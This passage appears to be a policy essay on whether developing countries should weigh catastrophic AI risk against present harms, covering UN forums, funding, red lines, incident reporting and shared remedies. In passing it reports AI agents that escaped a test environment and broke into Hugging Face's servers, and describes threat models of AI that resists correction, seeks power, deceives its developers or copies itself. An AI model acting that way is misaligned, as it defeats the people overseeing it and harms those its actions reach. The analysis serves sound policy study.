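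The difference comes partly from the Security Council's mandate, which covers threats to peace. A shortage of processors in Malawi is important but not obviously such a threat. A Council meeting on frontier AI therefore did not take time away from capacity-building. If it displaced anything, it was probably another security matter, such as autonomous weapons or one of the wars on the Council's agenda.

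The move still puts most developing countries at a disadvantage, because the G77 has a large majority in the Assembly but no veto in the Council. If governments come to treat loss of control mainly as a security problem, the rules may be written by the Council, where most of the G77 has no vote, or by the United States and China between themselves. A government can reasonably worry about this even if it thinks the danger is real and deserves more time.

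The November summit in Bridgetown may have offset this a little, since Barbados hosted it and Guterres asked all member states to work on a framework. But it also adds to the evidence that attention to catastrophic risk rose quickly in the last months of 2026. Most of the texts in the table predate that rise, so later ones may differ. The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be the first chance to see whether the AI divide keeps its own theme once governments have had a year of incidents to discuss.

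### Money

Spending could be better evidence of what governments care about than texts, which are easy to write. Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI began as a request in the Global Digital Compact for options on voluntary financing, which committed nobody to contribute. The fund had a target of 3 billion US dollars. In July 2026 the Panel was still calling it a proposal that "may help", and there is no sign since then that any government has paid into it.

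Governments have funded safety institutes, but the sums are small. Britain put £100 million into its taskforce in 2023, the US Congress gave its institute US$10 million in 2024, and Canada promised C$50 million over five years. Together these early commitments come to about US$170 million, less than 6 per cent of the Global Fund's target. The institutes' budgets have changed since then, but they would need to be many times larger to explain why the fund is empty.

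These are also national budgets, and the UN has no safety institute competing with capacity-building for its money. Governments have sometimes announced both kinds of spending together. At the Bletchley Park summit, which critics attacked for its attention to existential risk, Britain and its partners announced an £80 million programme on AI for development, beginning in Africa.

Cuts to foreign aid are a more likely explanation. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, and Britain decided the same year to cut aid to pay for more defence spending. Neither government gave AI safety as a reason. Both decisions made it harder to raise 3 billion dollars for developing countries, whatever the purpose.

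The Global Fund is small by the industry's standards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle were on course for about 770 billion dollars of capital spending in 2026, a rate at which they would spend the equivalent of the whole fund in a day and a half.

### What developing countries won

Developing countries won a large share of the Panel's seats. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Seventeen members come from G77 countries and two from China, together just under half the Panel. Eight of the 40 members are African, roughly in line with Africa's share of the world's population. But the G77 and China together have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so the North is still over-represented.

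Counting members by nationality also makes the Panel look more Southern than it is. Senegal's member, Adji Bousso Dieng, teaches at Princeton, and Nigeria's, Rita Orji, teaches at Dalhousie University in Canada. They may know a lot about AI in West Africa, but they do not face the shortage of computing power that researchers in Dakar face.

The leadership is more evenly shared. Bengio, a Canadian, co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes that choice as an effort to shift influence away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums. Estonia, however, belongs to both the European Union and NATO.

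Developing countries also won an official finding on the concentration of AI, with figures they can cite from a body that all UN members set up. According to the Panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 per cent. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91 per cent of these models. The Panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

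The Panel's description of the gap does not, however, oblige any country to share processors, transfer technology or pay for training. In July the G77 asked the UN to put the Secretary-General's voluntary options into practice and did not press for such an obligation. Donors would therefore have decided how much to give even if the G77's request had been met in full.

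## Do developing countries have their own reasons to fear an AI catastrophe?

Some researchers from developing countries think their governments worry too little about frontier AI. They argue that a disaster a rich country could cope with might overwhelm a poorer one with few doctors, weak courts or a recent civil war. Past epidemics mostly support this claim, though they can't show how likely an AI catastrophe is. The claim doesn't apply to extinction, which rich countries wouldn't survive either.

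### Six routes to harm

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case that developing countries have their own reasons to fear an AI catastrophe. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, which studies AI safety in Nairobi, and has a research post at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The paper defines "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable mental work at least as well as people, and it forecast such systems within five to ten years. Its examples of AI agents acting independently included one that had ordered a pizza through a text-to-voice converter. Less than two years later, agents were breaking into companies' servers, so the paper's forecast of growing autonomy has held up well.

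The paper describes six ways in which such AI could harm developing countries.

| Route | How AI would cause the harm | Why many developing countries would suffer more |
|---|---|---|
| Economic decline | Companies automate work they now send abroad | Cheap labour is their main advantage in trade |
| Deadlier wars | Autonomous weapons let small groups attack on a large scale, and models help them design bioweapons | They have more armed conflicts, and foreign powers often supply the weapons |
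| Lasting dictatorship | AI agents watch, censor and threaten dissidents around the clock | Courts, privacy laws and civil society are often too weak to stop a government |
| Manipulation | A system that knows its users well gains their trust and steers their choices | People trust AI more and have less schooling on average |
| Cultural subordination | Businesses and governments adopt models with Western norms | Further training on local data changes those norms only slightly |
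| Mass death | An AI system with the wrong goal resists correction and seeks power | The paper names no particular weakness |

Of these, only mass death and bioweapons are clearly catastrophic risks. A dictatorship that AI made permanent might even count as existential if it spread widely enough. A minister could worry about the other dangers without expecting a catastrophe.

The risk of dictatorship is greatest if AI does what its owner wants. Abungu and colleagues point out that an autocrat might prefer machines to soldiers because soldiers are more likely to disobey out of conscience. Mass death from a runaway system, by contrast, requires an AI that does not obey. Completely solving loss of control would therefore leave a dissident in Harare no safer from the state, and might make the police more effective.

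On war, the paper answers the objection that armed groups in poor countries lack the knowledge and computing power to use advanced AI. It argues that foreign governments can supply them, as Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have allegedly done in Sudan's war, and that prices tend to fall, as they did for drones. Both points are convincing for weapons but less so for the most capable models, because developers can run these on their own servers and cut off a customer's access.

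People in developing countries could have their own moral reasons to fear an AI catastrophe. The paper calls mass deaths from AI particularly unjust in countries that neither developed the technology nor gained most from it. It adds that extinction would violate the care for future generations in the traditions of many Southern communities, citing a 1955 account from southern Africa. It does not claim that a runaway AI would be more dangerous to people in these countries than to people elsewhere.

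The paper's argument about weak institutions concerns regulators and courts more than hospitals or cyber defences. According to the paper, no regulator in the South was yet known to have investigated the use of AI in its own society. That was probably too pessimistic. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, and let it resume only after it agreed to inform users and allow them to object. But few developing countries have a market as large as Brazil's to bargain with.

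### An outbreak in a country with few doctors

If someone used an AI model to help make a virus as deadly as Ebola, and it reached a poor country first, the outbreak might resemble the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. Nobody is known to have used AI this way.

The first known patient in the West African Ebola epidemic, a small child in Guinea, died in December 2013, but laboratories did not identify the virus until the following March. Liberia had roughly 50 doctors for more than 4 million people. The official count was about 28,600 cases and more than 11,300 deaths, almost all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and it missed many deaths.

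Hospitals in the United States and Europe treated 27 Ebola patients during the epidemic, and five of them (19 per cent) died. The comparison is rough because there were few patients and many were health workers evacuated from West Africa. But intensive care, which a Liberian clinic could not offer, probably accounts for much of the difference.

Poor countries may also wait longer for a vaccine. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, about one in ten Africans was fully vaccinated, compared with about seven in ten people in high-income countries.

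Covid-19 also shows that the poorest do not always suffer most. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. Low-income countries had about 9 per cent of the world's people but 4 per cent of these deaths, while lower-middle-income countries, such as India, had 53 per cent of the deaths. The poorest countries have young populations, and Covid-19 mostly killed the old. Many of these countries also keep poor records of deaths, so the 4 per cent is uncertain. A virus that killed young adults could reverse the pattern.

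Weak health systems usually raise an outbreak's toll, but how much depends on the disease. The case doesn't show how likely an outbreak is. AI could make outbreaks easier to start, in which case Liberia's shortage of doctors would matter more often.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more mixed. In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti began attacking Costa Rica's government. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency and said the attack had hit 27 public institutions. Weeks later another attack forced the public health service to take its digital records offline. But a year earlier Conti had also forced the health service in Ireland, one of the richest countries in Europe, to shut down its computers. Neither Conti attack needed AI. A group with AI agents could attack more institutions at once, and a ministry with two security engineers would struggle to match Hugging Face's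 response in July 2026.

### What could these countries do?

Abungu and colleagues think domestic regulation would achieve little. If a model is available online, people can get round a national ban with a virtual private network, which hides their location. The data centres that run the model may also be in another country. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio similarly told the Security Council that individual countries could not contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua.

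The paper therefore advises governments to influence the technology while companies are still developing it. It makes three main recommendations:

- appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI specifically, and not just AI in general;
- write national and regional policies that pay special attention to its risks;
- form coalitions that press the leading companies and Western governments to consider its effects on developing countries.

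None of this would cost much, but the paper does not explain why a company in San Francisco would listen. An earlier paper, by Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, tries to identify what influence these countries have. It argues that India, Singapore, Brazil and some others could matter more to preventing a global catastrophe than most researchers assume, for four reasons:

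1. Companies may train dangerous models on supercomputers or in data centres on their territory, where local law applies.
2. Companies hire people, some of them in developing countries, to rate models' answers, and use the ratings in training. The host governments could influence how this work is done.
3. Some developers publish powerful models, which people in these countries could train further into something more dangerous. Local rules could make that less likely.
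4. Developing countries have often shaped international rules, as they did on climate change and intellectual property, and could do the same for AI.

The claim about computing looks weaker than it did in 2023. India's national programme had 18 supercomputers, and the best ranked 75th in the world. The paper used 10 megawatts as a rough minimum for a data centre that could train the most capable models, but OpenAI's planned site in Texas is 120 times that size. The paper also described India as unlikely to lose access to the best chips, yet the short-lived American chip caps of 2025 would have limited sales to India. However, Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres in India over ten years, which would give the Indian government real influence if the companies used them for training.

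Rating work gives a government less influence because a company can move it to another country or have an AI model do some of it. Other countries have a reason to care about Indian or Brazilian law because people there can train published models further, but this gives neither country much power over OpenAI.

The claim about international rules is the strongest for most developing countries, because influencing those rules requires votes rather than processors. But Abungu and colleagues saw that this influence could work against safety. In the debate over climate change, many developing countries came to believe that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if developing countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. The G77 moved somewhat towards that view in its July 2026 statement, though the statement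 did not mention superhuman systems.

### Safety institutes in the South

An AI safety institute tests models and advises its government on their risks. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report for the Paris summit of February 2025, asked rich countries to help set up such institutes in the Global South. It was written by Podar, Baffour and other youth advocates from countries including Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, India, Bangladesh and the United States. The report called for a feasibility study within six months, detailed plans and funding proposals within a year, and the first groundwork within two years. Existing institutes would share staff and technology, adapt their safety methods to local languages and laws, and agree in advance on how to send experts during an AI emergency.

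Their main argument to rich countries is that weak regulation anywhere can endanger people everywhere. They cite Chinese infant formula that contained the toxic chemical melamine in 2008. It affected more than 300,000 children, and 24 countries banned the products. But the example may instead show that regulation helps most where a product is made, since nearly all the sick children were in China, where the milk was produced. For frontier AI, those places are the United States and China. An institute in Accra could find faults in a model that Ghanaians use, but it could not make the developer fix them.

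African researchers have made a similar proposal. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African AI Safety Institute, a yearly forum under the African Union, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. These tests would fill a gap, since developers have little commercial reason to run them.

Institutes like these would also let governments check what companies tell them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council in September 2026 that states should have evaluation and verification systems for frontier models. A government without trained evaluators could not use such systems and would have to rely on Anthropic or the US government. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to which Kenya already belongs, promises in its mission statement to help countries "at all stages of development" share AI's benefits. It does not promise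 them access to unreleased models, which evaluators need most.

### Which governments support controls on frontier AI?

Kenya and South Africa are the clearest examples of developing countries among the first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI. Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to the G77 but are wealthy, also signed, according to the list on the Finnish president's website. So did Kazakhstan and Türkiye, two middle-income countries outside the group. The first list had no signatories from Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia or the Pacific islands.

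More developing countries had signed an earlier text at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ministers from Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The full list of signatories is in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration the year before, according to the UK government.

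Perhaps governments find it easier to acknowledge a danger than to support mandatory testing and a possible new international institution. But Finland and Norway may also have approached fewer governments, and a head of government's signature is harder to get than a technology minister's. South Africa, by contrast, signed in 2026 but not in Seoul.

Developing countries were almost absent from the next such text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed on 9 November, of which only Bahrain is outside Europe and North America. The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Published results would be most useful to countries that cannot run the tests themselves, but few of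 those countries helped decide what the tests should measure. Both texts remained open for others to join.

### What do people in developing countries think?

People in developing countries are often more hopeful about AI than people in Europe and North America. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did. They treat this trust as a weakness, because people who trust a system are easier to manipulate. In Brazil, people's trust in AI was much higher than their understanding of it.

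Trust in AI may also be reasonable, because a mediocre medical chatbot helps someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor more than it helps someone in Toronto.

Brazil is an exception to the regional pattern. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about AI, roughly the same share as in the United States. Only 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans, Germans and Japanese, so opinions in India and Kenya could change quickly as people learn more.

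These surveys measured trust, excitement and general concern, so they provide little evidence about fear of catastrophe. Someone can trust a chatbot with homework and still fear that a terrorist will use one. The surveys do suggest that a politician in Delhi or Nairobi has less to gain from warning about AI than one in Washington.

### Should clinics and regulators come first?

Someone who shares the G77's priorities could accept nearly everything above and still object that if poor countries are vulnerable because they lack doctors, reliable electricity and competent regulators, they should spend their money on those first. More doctors would have saved lives in Liberia's 2014 epidemic, which had nothing to do with AI, and there will be more natural epidemics. Clinics are useful even if no AI model ever helps anyone make a weapon, whereas a government could pay experts to study superintelligence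 for ten years and gain nothing. Abungu and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that money and AI expertise are scarce in these countries "while other priorities are endless".

To guard against outbreaks and cyberattacks, a national budget is better spent on clinics and computer security. Both protect people against many dangers, and a health ministry can start improving them without waiting for AI companies in California to act.

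Spending on health care is a weaker answer to loss of control over AI. Clinics would not protect Liberians from an AI system that nobody could stop, so their safety would depend on what a few foreign developers did beforehand. Trying to influence those developers costs far less than running a health service, and a government can do both. Kenya's president, for example, signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, which required no cuts to health care.

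The main drawback of discussing frontier AI at the UN is that it takes up small delegations' time. A diplomat who spends the afternoon on it may miss the talks on who will pay for the Global Fund.

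## Do present harms and catastrophic risks share causes and remedies?

Small delegations would lose less by attending talks on frontier AI if measures against catastrophic risks also protected people from surveillance and wrongful welfare decisions. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 are based on the assumption that they would, which is partly right. A lack of accountability contributes to both present harms and catastrophic risks, and incident reporting and whistleblower protection can help against both. But computing-power thresholds do almost nothing about present harms, and limits on open models could make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies.

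### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is what people usually picture, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. With accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change builds up in a similar way, since each emission does little harm by itself.

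Her main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and criminals can easily break into household devices. The collapse then goes like this:

1. A cyberattack that uses AI knocks out power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts stop essential services and crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable.
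3. People who no longer trust official information riot, which makes it harder to restore order.
4. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
5. So many systems fail together that civilisation may never recover.

In this story, surveillance and disinformation make recovery harder but do not cause the blackout. An attack on the grids of three continents would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. The scenario therefore shows more clearly how present harms could worsen a catastrophe than how they could add up to one.

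Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. But Covid-19 is evidence that shocks travel fast, not that a connected world can't recover from them. World output was back above its 2019 level by 2021.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, and she wants researchers to test the idea with computer simulations. She doesn't say how to tell when the harms have reached a dangerous level. Until someone works that out, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

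### Present AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, they argue that AI could raise existential risk even if nobody builds a system as capable as a human. They take the term "existential risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. It means a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity might survive but which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

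One of their causal chains starts with social media and has four links:

1. Companies use AI to choose posts that keep people on their sites, and posts that make people angry often do. This is well documented.
2. Such posts make people more hostile to their political opponents. Here the evidence is mixed. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta showed tens of thousands of users their posts in order of time for three months, which did not measurably change polarisation. In a 2025 experiment on X, seeing fewer hostile posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points out of 100.
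3. Elected politicians become less willing to compromise, so laws on urgent problems fail. This often happens, but an already polarised US Senate passed a $2.2 trillion pandemic relief bill by 96 votes to 0 in March 2020.
4. Weak laws and low trust leave society less able to deal with a pandemic or another disaster. A comparison of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found fewer Covid-19 infections where people trusted their governments and one another more, though other differences between the countries might partly explain this.

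If each of the last three links had an even chance of holding, the whole chain would have a one-in-eight chance of holding. These odds are only illustrative, but even a one-in-eight chance could matter if the resulting disaster were bad enough.

Rights organisations would be unwise to rest their case on the argument that present harms add to existential risk. When Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mapped the causal chains they had described, tension between states affected five of the six sources of existential risk. AI surveillance affected only one, the danger of a lasting repressive regime, so it seemed "of less concern". They call such comparisons highly uncertain. Still, anyone who cares about present harms only as risk factors will rank some of them very low, even though locking up Guillermo Ibarrola in Buenos Aires was wrong whether or not it made human extinction more likely.

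### Four causes they may share

Campaigners and researchers often blame both present harms and catastrophic risks on concentrated power, the race to develop AI, opacity and a lack of accountability. All four exist, but the evidence that they contribute to both kinds of harm is stronger for some than for others.

The Scientific Panel's figures show that computing power is concentrated, and NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) finds the same for data and talent. A dominant company can also influence what counts as safe. In Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, Anja Kaspersen of the engineers' association IEEE says the most consequential decisions are spread across choices about system design and technical standards, not made mainly in treaties.

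It is less clear whether concentration causes the harm. The Indian state of Telangana, whose software helped to cancel poor families' food cards, got its record-matching technology from a company in Hyderabad, not from a large Silicon Valley company. Concentration could also either raise or lower catastrophic risk. A few very powerful companies could do more damage or gain too much control, but inspectors can watch a few developers more easily than hundreds.

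Racing to develop AI probably contributes more to catastrophic risk than to most present harms. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how rivalry between states or companies encourages developers to cut corners on safety, which could be disastrous if they were still doing so when someone built human-level AI. When the heads of leading companies backed a slowdown in September 2026, they suggested that competition was pushing them faster than they thought wise. Their testimony is useful, but nobody has measured how much safety work the race has prevented.

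Haste also leads to present harms in consumer products. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Google, hurrying to answer ChatGPT, had overruled staff who thought its chatbot Bard was not ready. Governments feel pressure to keep up too. *AI regulation talk*, published on the digital justice website Bot Populi, compares them to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run just to stay in the same place. Telangana, however, was not competing with anyone when it adopted its software to find ineligible families.

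Opacity contributes to both kinds of harm, but it takes two forms. Telangana's officials could have explained how their software matched records and why they had set it up that way. OpenAI can't fully explain why its agents behaved as they did, because nobody can reliably read a model's reasons from the billions of numbers inside it. A disclosure law would help in Telangana's case, but OpenAI's also requires better science. Kasirzadeh points out that research on making models understandable began with social harms and now also informs work on existential risk.

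Missing accountability is the best-supported common cause. Telangana's families got no notice, and Australia's government did not learn for months that its health statistics had been breached. In both cases the organisation that caused the harm also controlled the information about it. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the Scientific Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, but found that governance was largely voluntary and concentrated inside companies. Chatham House also notes that the Panel's concerns include weak methods for evaluating AI agents and for reducing bias.

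### Which remedies help with both?

Kasirzadeh thinks the two kinds of existential risk need different institutions. She would put decisive risk under central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she would have many bodies each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She would combine the two in one tiered system.

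The table applies the same question to eight remedies. Few have been in use long enough for anyone to measure their effects, so the last column is a judgement based on how each would work.

| Remedy | Effect on present harms | Effect on catastrophic risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Can reveal bias and failures in neglected languages | Can reveal dangerous knowledge or a tendency to deceive | Helps with both if the tests cover both |
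| Incident reporting | Shows when one person's case belongs to a pattern | Warns other developers after a small failure | Helps with both |
| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Deters less, since no company could pay for millions of deaths | Mostly helps with present harms |
| Prohibited uses ("red lines") | Can stop mass surveillance, which more accurate software would not make acceptable | Can keep AI from making nuclear launch decisions | Helps with both, but each ban covers only its own subject |
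| Whistleblower protection | Brings out harms that a company knows about and hides | Brings out dangerous behaviour in unreleased models | Helps with both |
| Limits on open models | Could reduce some abuse, such as fake sexual images, but take away tools that poorer countries can adapt | Keep dangerous models from people who would remove the safeguards | Helps against catastrophe, partly at the other's cost |
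| Compute thresholds | Miss the small systems that police and welfare offices use | Single out the largest models for extra checks | Helps almost only against catastrophe |
| Pacing | Leaves existing systems alone, but gives regulators and workers time | Gives safety research time to catch up | Mostly helps against catastrophe, and could shut latecomers out |

Testing before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Developers also need rules for training and testing models internally. Türk's office may already have a suitable approach. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the office's June 2026 report centres on human rights due diligence, meaning regular checks for possible harm to people's rights, and explains states' obligations throughout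 an AI system's life. Such checks could cover both a biased hiring tool and a badly contained agent if a government required them from the design stage onward.

Liability law often leaves out present harms as well. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for discrimination or financial loss alone. A family that lost its benefits would have to rely on another law. Lawmakers could require developers to insure against catastrophes, as many countries require of nuclear operators, but no payment could make up for extinction.

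Whistleblowers have been useful on both present harms and catastrophic risks. In 2021 Frances Haugen released documents showing that Facebook knew it had too little moderation in several languages spoken in Ethiopia, where posts were inciting violence. In 2024 OpenAI staff alleged that the company had restricted warnings to regulators. Whistleblower laws can still favour one kind of report. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but someone who reported a biased model would have to rely on other laws. Few such laws cover a contractor's employee who labels data in Nairobi.

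Compute thresholds trigger extra duties for developers of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶. Software that matches names in a welfare database uses a tiny fraction of either, so the thresholds don't cover it. They can also miss strong models. DeepSeek's V3, trained in 2024 with about a third of the EU's threshold, performed close to the best American models of the time.

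### One reporting body, two cases

Suppose one national body had to handle two reports: one of a wrongly cancelled food card, like the rickshaw puller's in Telangana, and one of a break-in by AI agents, like the attack on Hugging Face. The body might work through them like this:

1. It receives the reports. The hacked company has engineers who can spot the attack, but the family may not know that software was involved. The body therefore has to accept complaints from ordinary people and the groups that help them, and not only from developers.
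2. It limits the damage. It tells the developer to stop the agents within minutes or hours, and tells the welfare office to restore the ration while the inquiry continues.
3. It secures the evidence. It needs the agents' logs and a copy of the model in one case, and the matched records and the software's settings in the other. After the July attack, 15 American state attorneys general had to demand that evidence be kept, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports.
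4. It looks for the cause. It asks why the test environment failed and why the agents attacked, or why a similar name was enough to cancel a card and whether any official checked.
5. It searches for similar cases. It warns other developers, since Anthropic, Meta and others have reported similar incidents, according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. It also has the welfare office recheck every card that the same rule cancelled.
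6. It publishes what it has learned. It can describe the welfare error fully once it has removed the family's name, but it may have to withhold details that would help someone repeat the attack.

The steps are the same in both cases, and in both the body needs the power to demand evidence, order a temporary stop and publish its findings. The staff would differ, because an expert in AI agents may know little about welfare law.

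The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident broadly enough for such a body, covering breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as well as serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure. California's definition is much narrower. Developers there must report loss of control if it causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model. The welfare case would not qualify, and the July attack might not either, since it injured nobody.

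The greatest practical difficulty is the number of cases. Telangana alone had more than 200,000 requests for review, while the known escapes by AI agents in 2026 are few. Staff could miss the report of an escape among the welfare complaints, or ministers could put all the best staff on escapes because they make headlines. American aviation deals with a similar problem by dividing the work. NASA runs a confidential system that takes in large numbers of reports about minor problems, and a separate board investigates crashes. An AI body could likewise have two teams with separate budgets and a shared public database.

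### Where the two agendas conflict

The strongest objection to joining the agendas is that some safety proposals would restrict two things developing countries are asking for. Networks of Southern organisations want public computing power, and the South Centre wants open models that countries can adapt.

The campaign for red lines illustrates the problem with open models. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil-society organisations, interviewed Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, which supports the campaign, in *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. Wang says it is vital that people can immediately deactivate any AI system they lose control of. Nobody can recall published weights, so this rule, taken literally, would forbid companies from publishing the weights of any model capable enough for loss of control to be a real danger.

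A small model that gives farmers advice in Bengali would hardly be affected in practice. The difficulty grows as open models become more capable, but developers can reduce it without ending open release. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed material related to biological weapons from a model's training data. This made the model much harder to retrain for dangerous work, though it could still use such information if someone supplied it. Such filtering may reduce the risk from weapons, but it wouldn't stop a published model from acting on a bad goal.

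Regulatory thresholds conflict less with public computing than they appear to. An Nvidia H100 processor, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40 per cent of its top speed. At that rate, a public facility with 1,000 of them would need about eight years to reach California's threshold and more than nine months to reach the EU's. Most researchers who shared it would never come near either. A facility large enough to compete with OpenAI would cross both, but it would pose the same dangers as a private one. Export controls on chips are a bigger obstacle to public computing than the thresholds are.

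Secrecy and security powers worry rights organisations more. To stop a terrorist from using a chatbot to design a weapon, a company has to monitor what its users ask. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might refer users to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. That is reasonable where courts are independent, but a government that calls its critics terrorists could demand the same monitoring and use it against them.

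Treating AI as a security matter can also push other harms aside. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the United States, Franco Giandana Gigena of Access Now said in another CIVICUS interview, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have formed defence partnerships. A company that works with the military has more reason to keep its models secret and may find it easier to do so.

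Funding could also be a problem. Disha Verma of the Global Tech Institute told CIVICUS that there is a "glaring lack of funds" for critical work on AI, while people who want to build safety institutes or set red lines get plenty of encouragement. This is one person's experience and does not show that safety work took the money. But if a coalition's funders pay only for work on catastrophic risk, its weaker members may end up endorsing a programme that is not their own.

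### Attempts to join the agendas

The largest attempt at a shared remedy so far is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the General Assembly in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including the Nigerian digital-rights group Paradigm Initiative, Gambia Participates and the Center for Media Research in Nepal. Yoshua Bengio also signed. He and Ressa co-chair the Scientific Panel, so both have personally endorsed a policy although the panel itself may not prescribe one.

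Scientists had earlier used the term "red lines" for a narrower list. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, deceives its developers, or helps with weapons or serious cyberattacks. Chinese and Western researchers issued it in March 2024 after a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. The 2025 campaign's examples also include social scoring, mass surveillance and sexual images of children. The campaign separates forbidden uses of AI by people from forbidden behaviours by the systems themselves. Inspectors could check for mass surveillance by examining cameras and contracts, but they would have to test a model to learn whether it can escape control.

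Global Partners Digital, a London-based rights group, proposed its own list of red lines in *Drawing the Line* (2026), published just before the Dialogue in Geneva. It asks for bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate people. It would reserve red lines for harms that are inherent in a system's purpose and that no safeguard can adequately prevent. This test fits social scoring well but would not obviously cover loss of control, which no system is built to cause. The two lists therefore overlap more on surveillance and social scoring than on extinction scenarios.

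By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on red lines. According to Wang, supporters had hoped that states would endorse some red lines at the New Delhi summit, consult at the Geneva Dialogue and open treaty negotiations by the end of the year. Even the timetable Guterres proposed in Bridgetown runs almost a year past the campaign's deadline.

The campaign points out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, have already rejected mass surveillance and social scoring by AI in a non-binding 2021 recommendation. It also gives the example of autonomous weapons, where a ban would address both a present harm and the fear of deadlier wars. In September, Türk cited reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before. But *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 100 countries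 wanted a binding agreement in November, and that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed it. After 13 years of talks, the countries agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. A broad coalition of smaller states could not overcome the objections of the states that make the weapons, and it may face the same difficulty over frontier AI.

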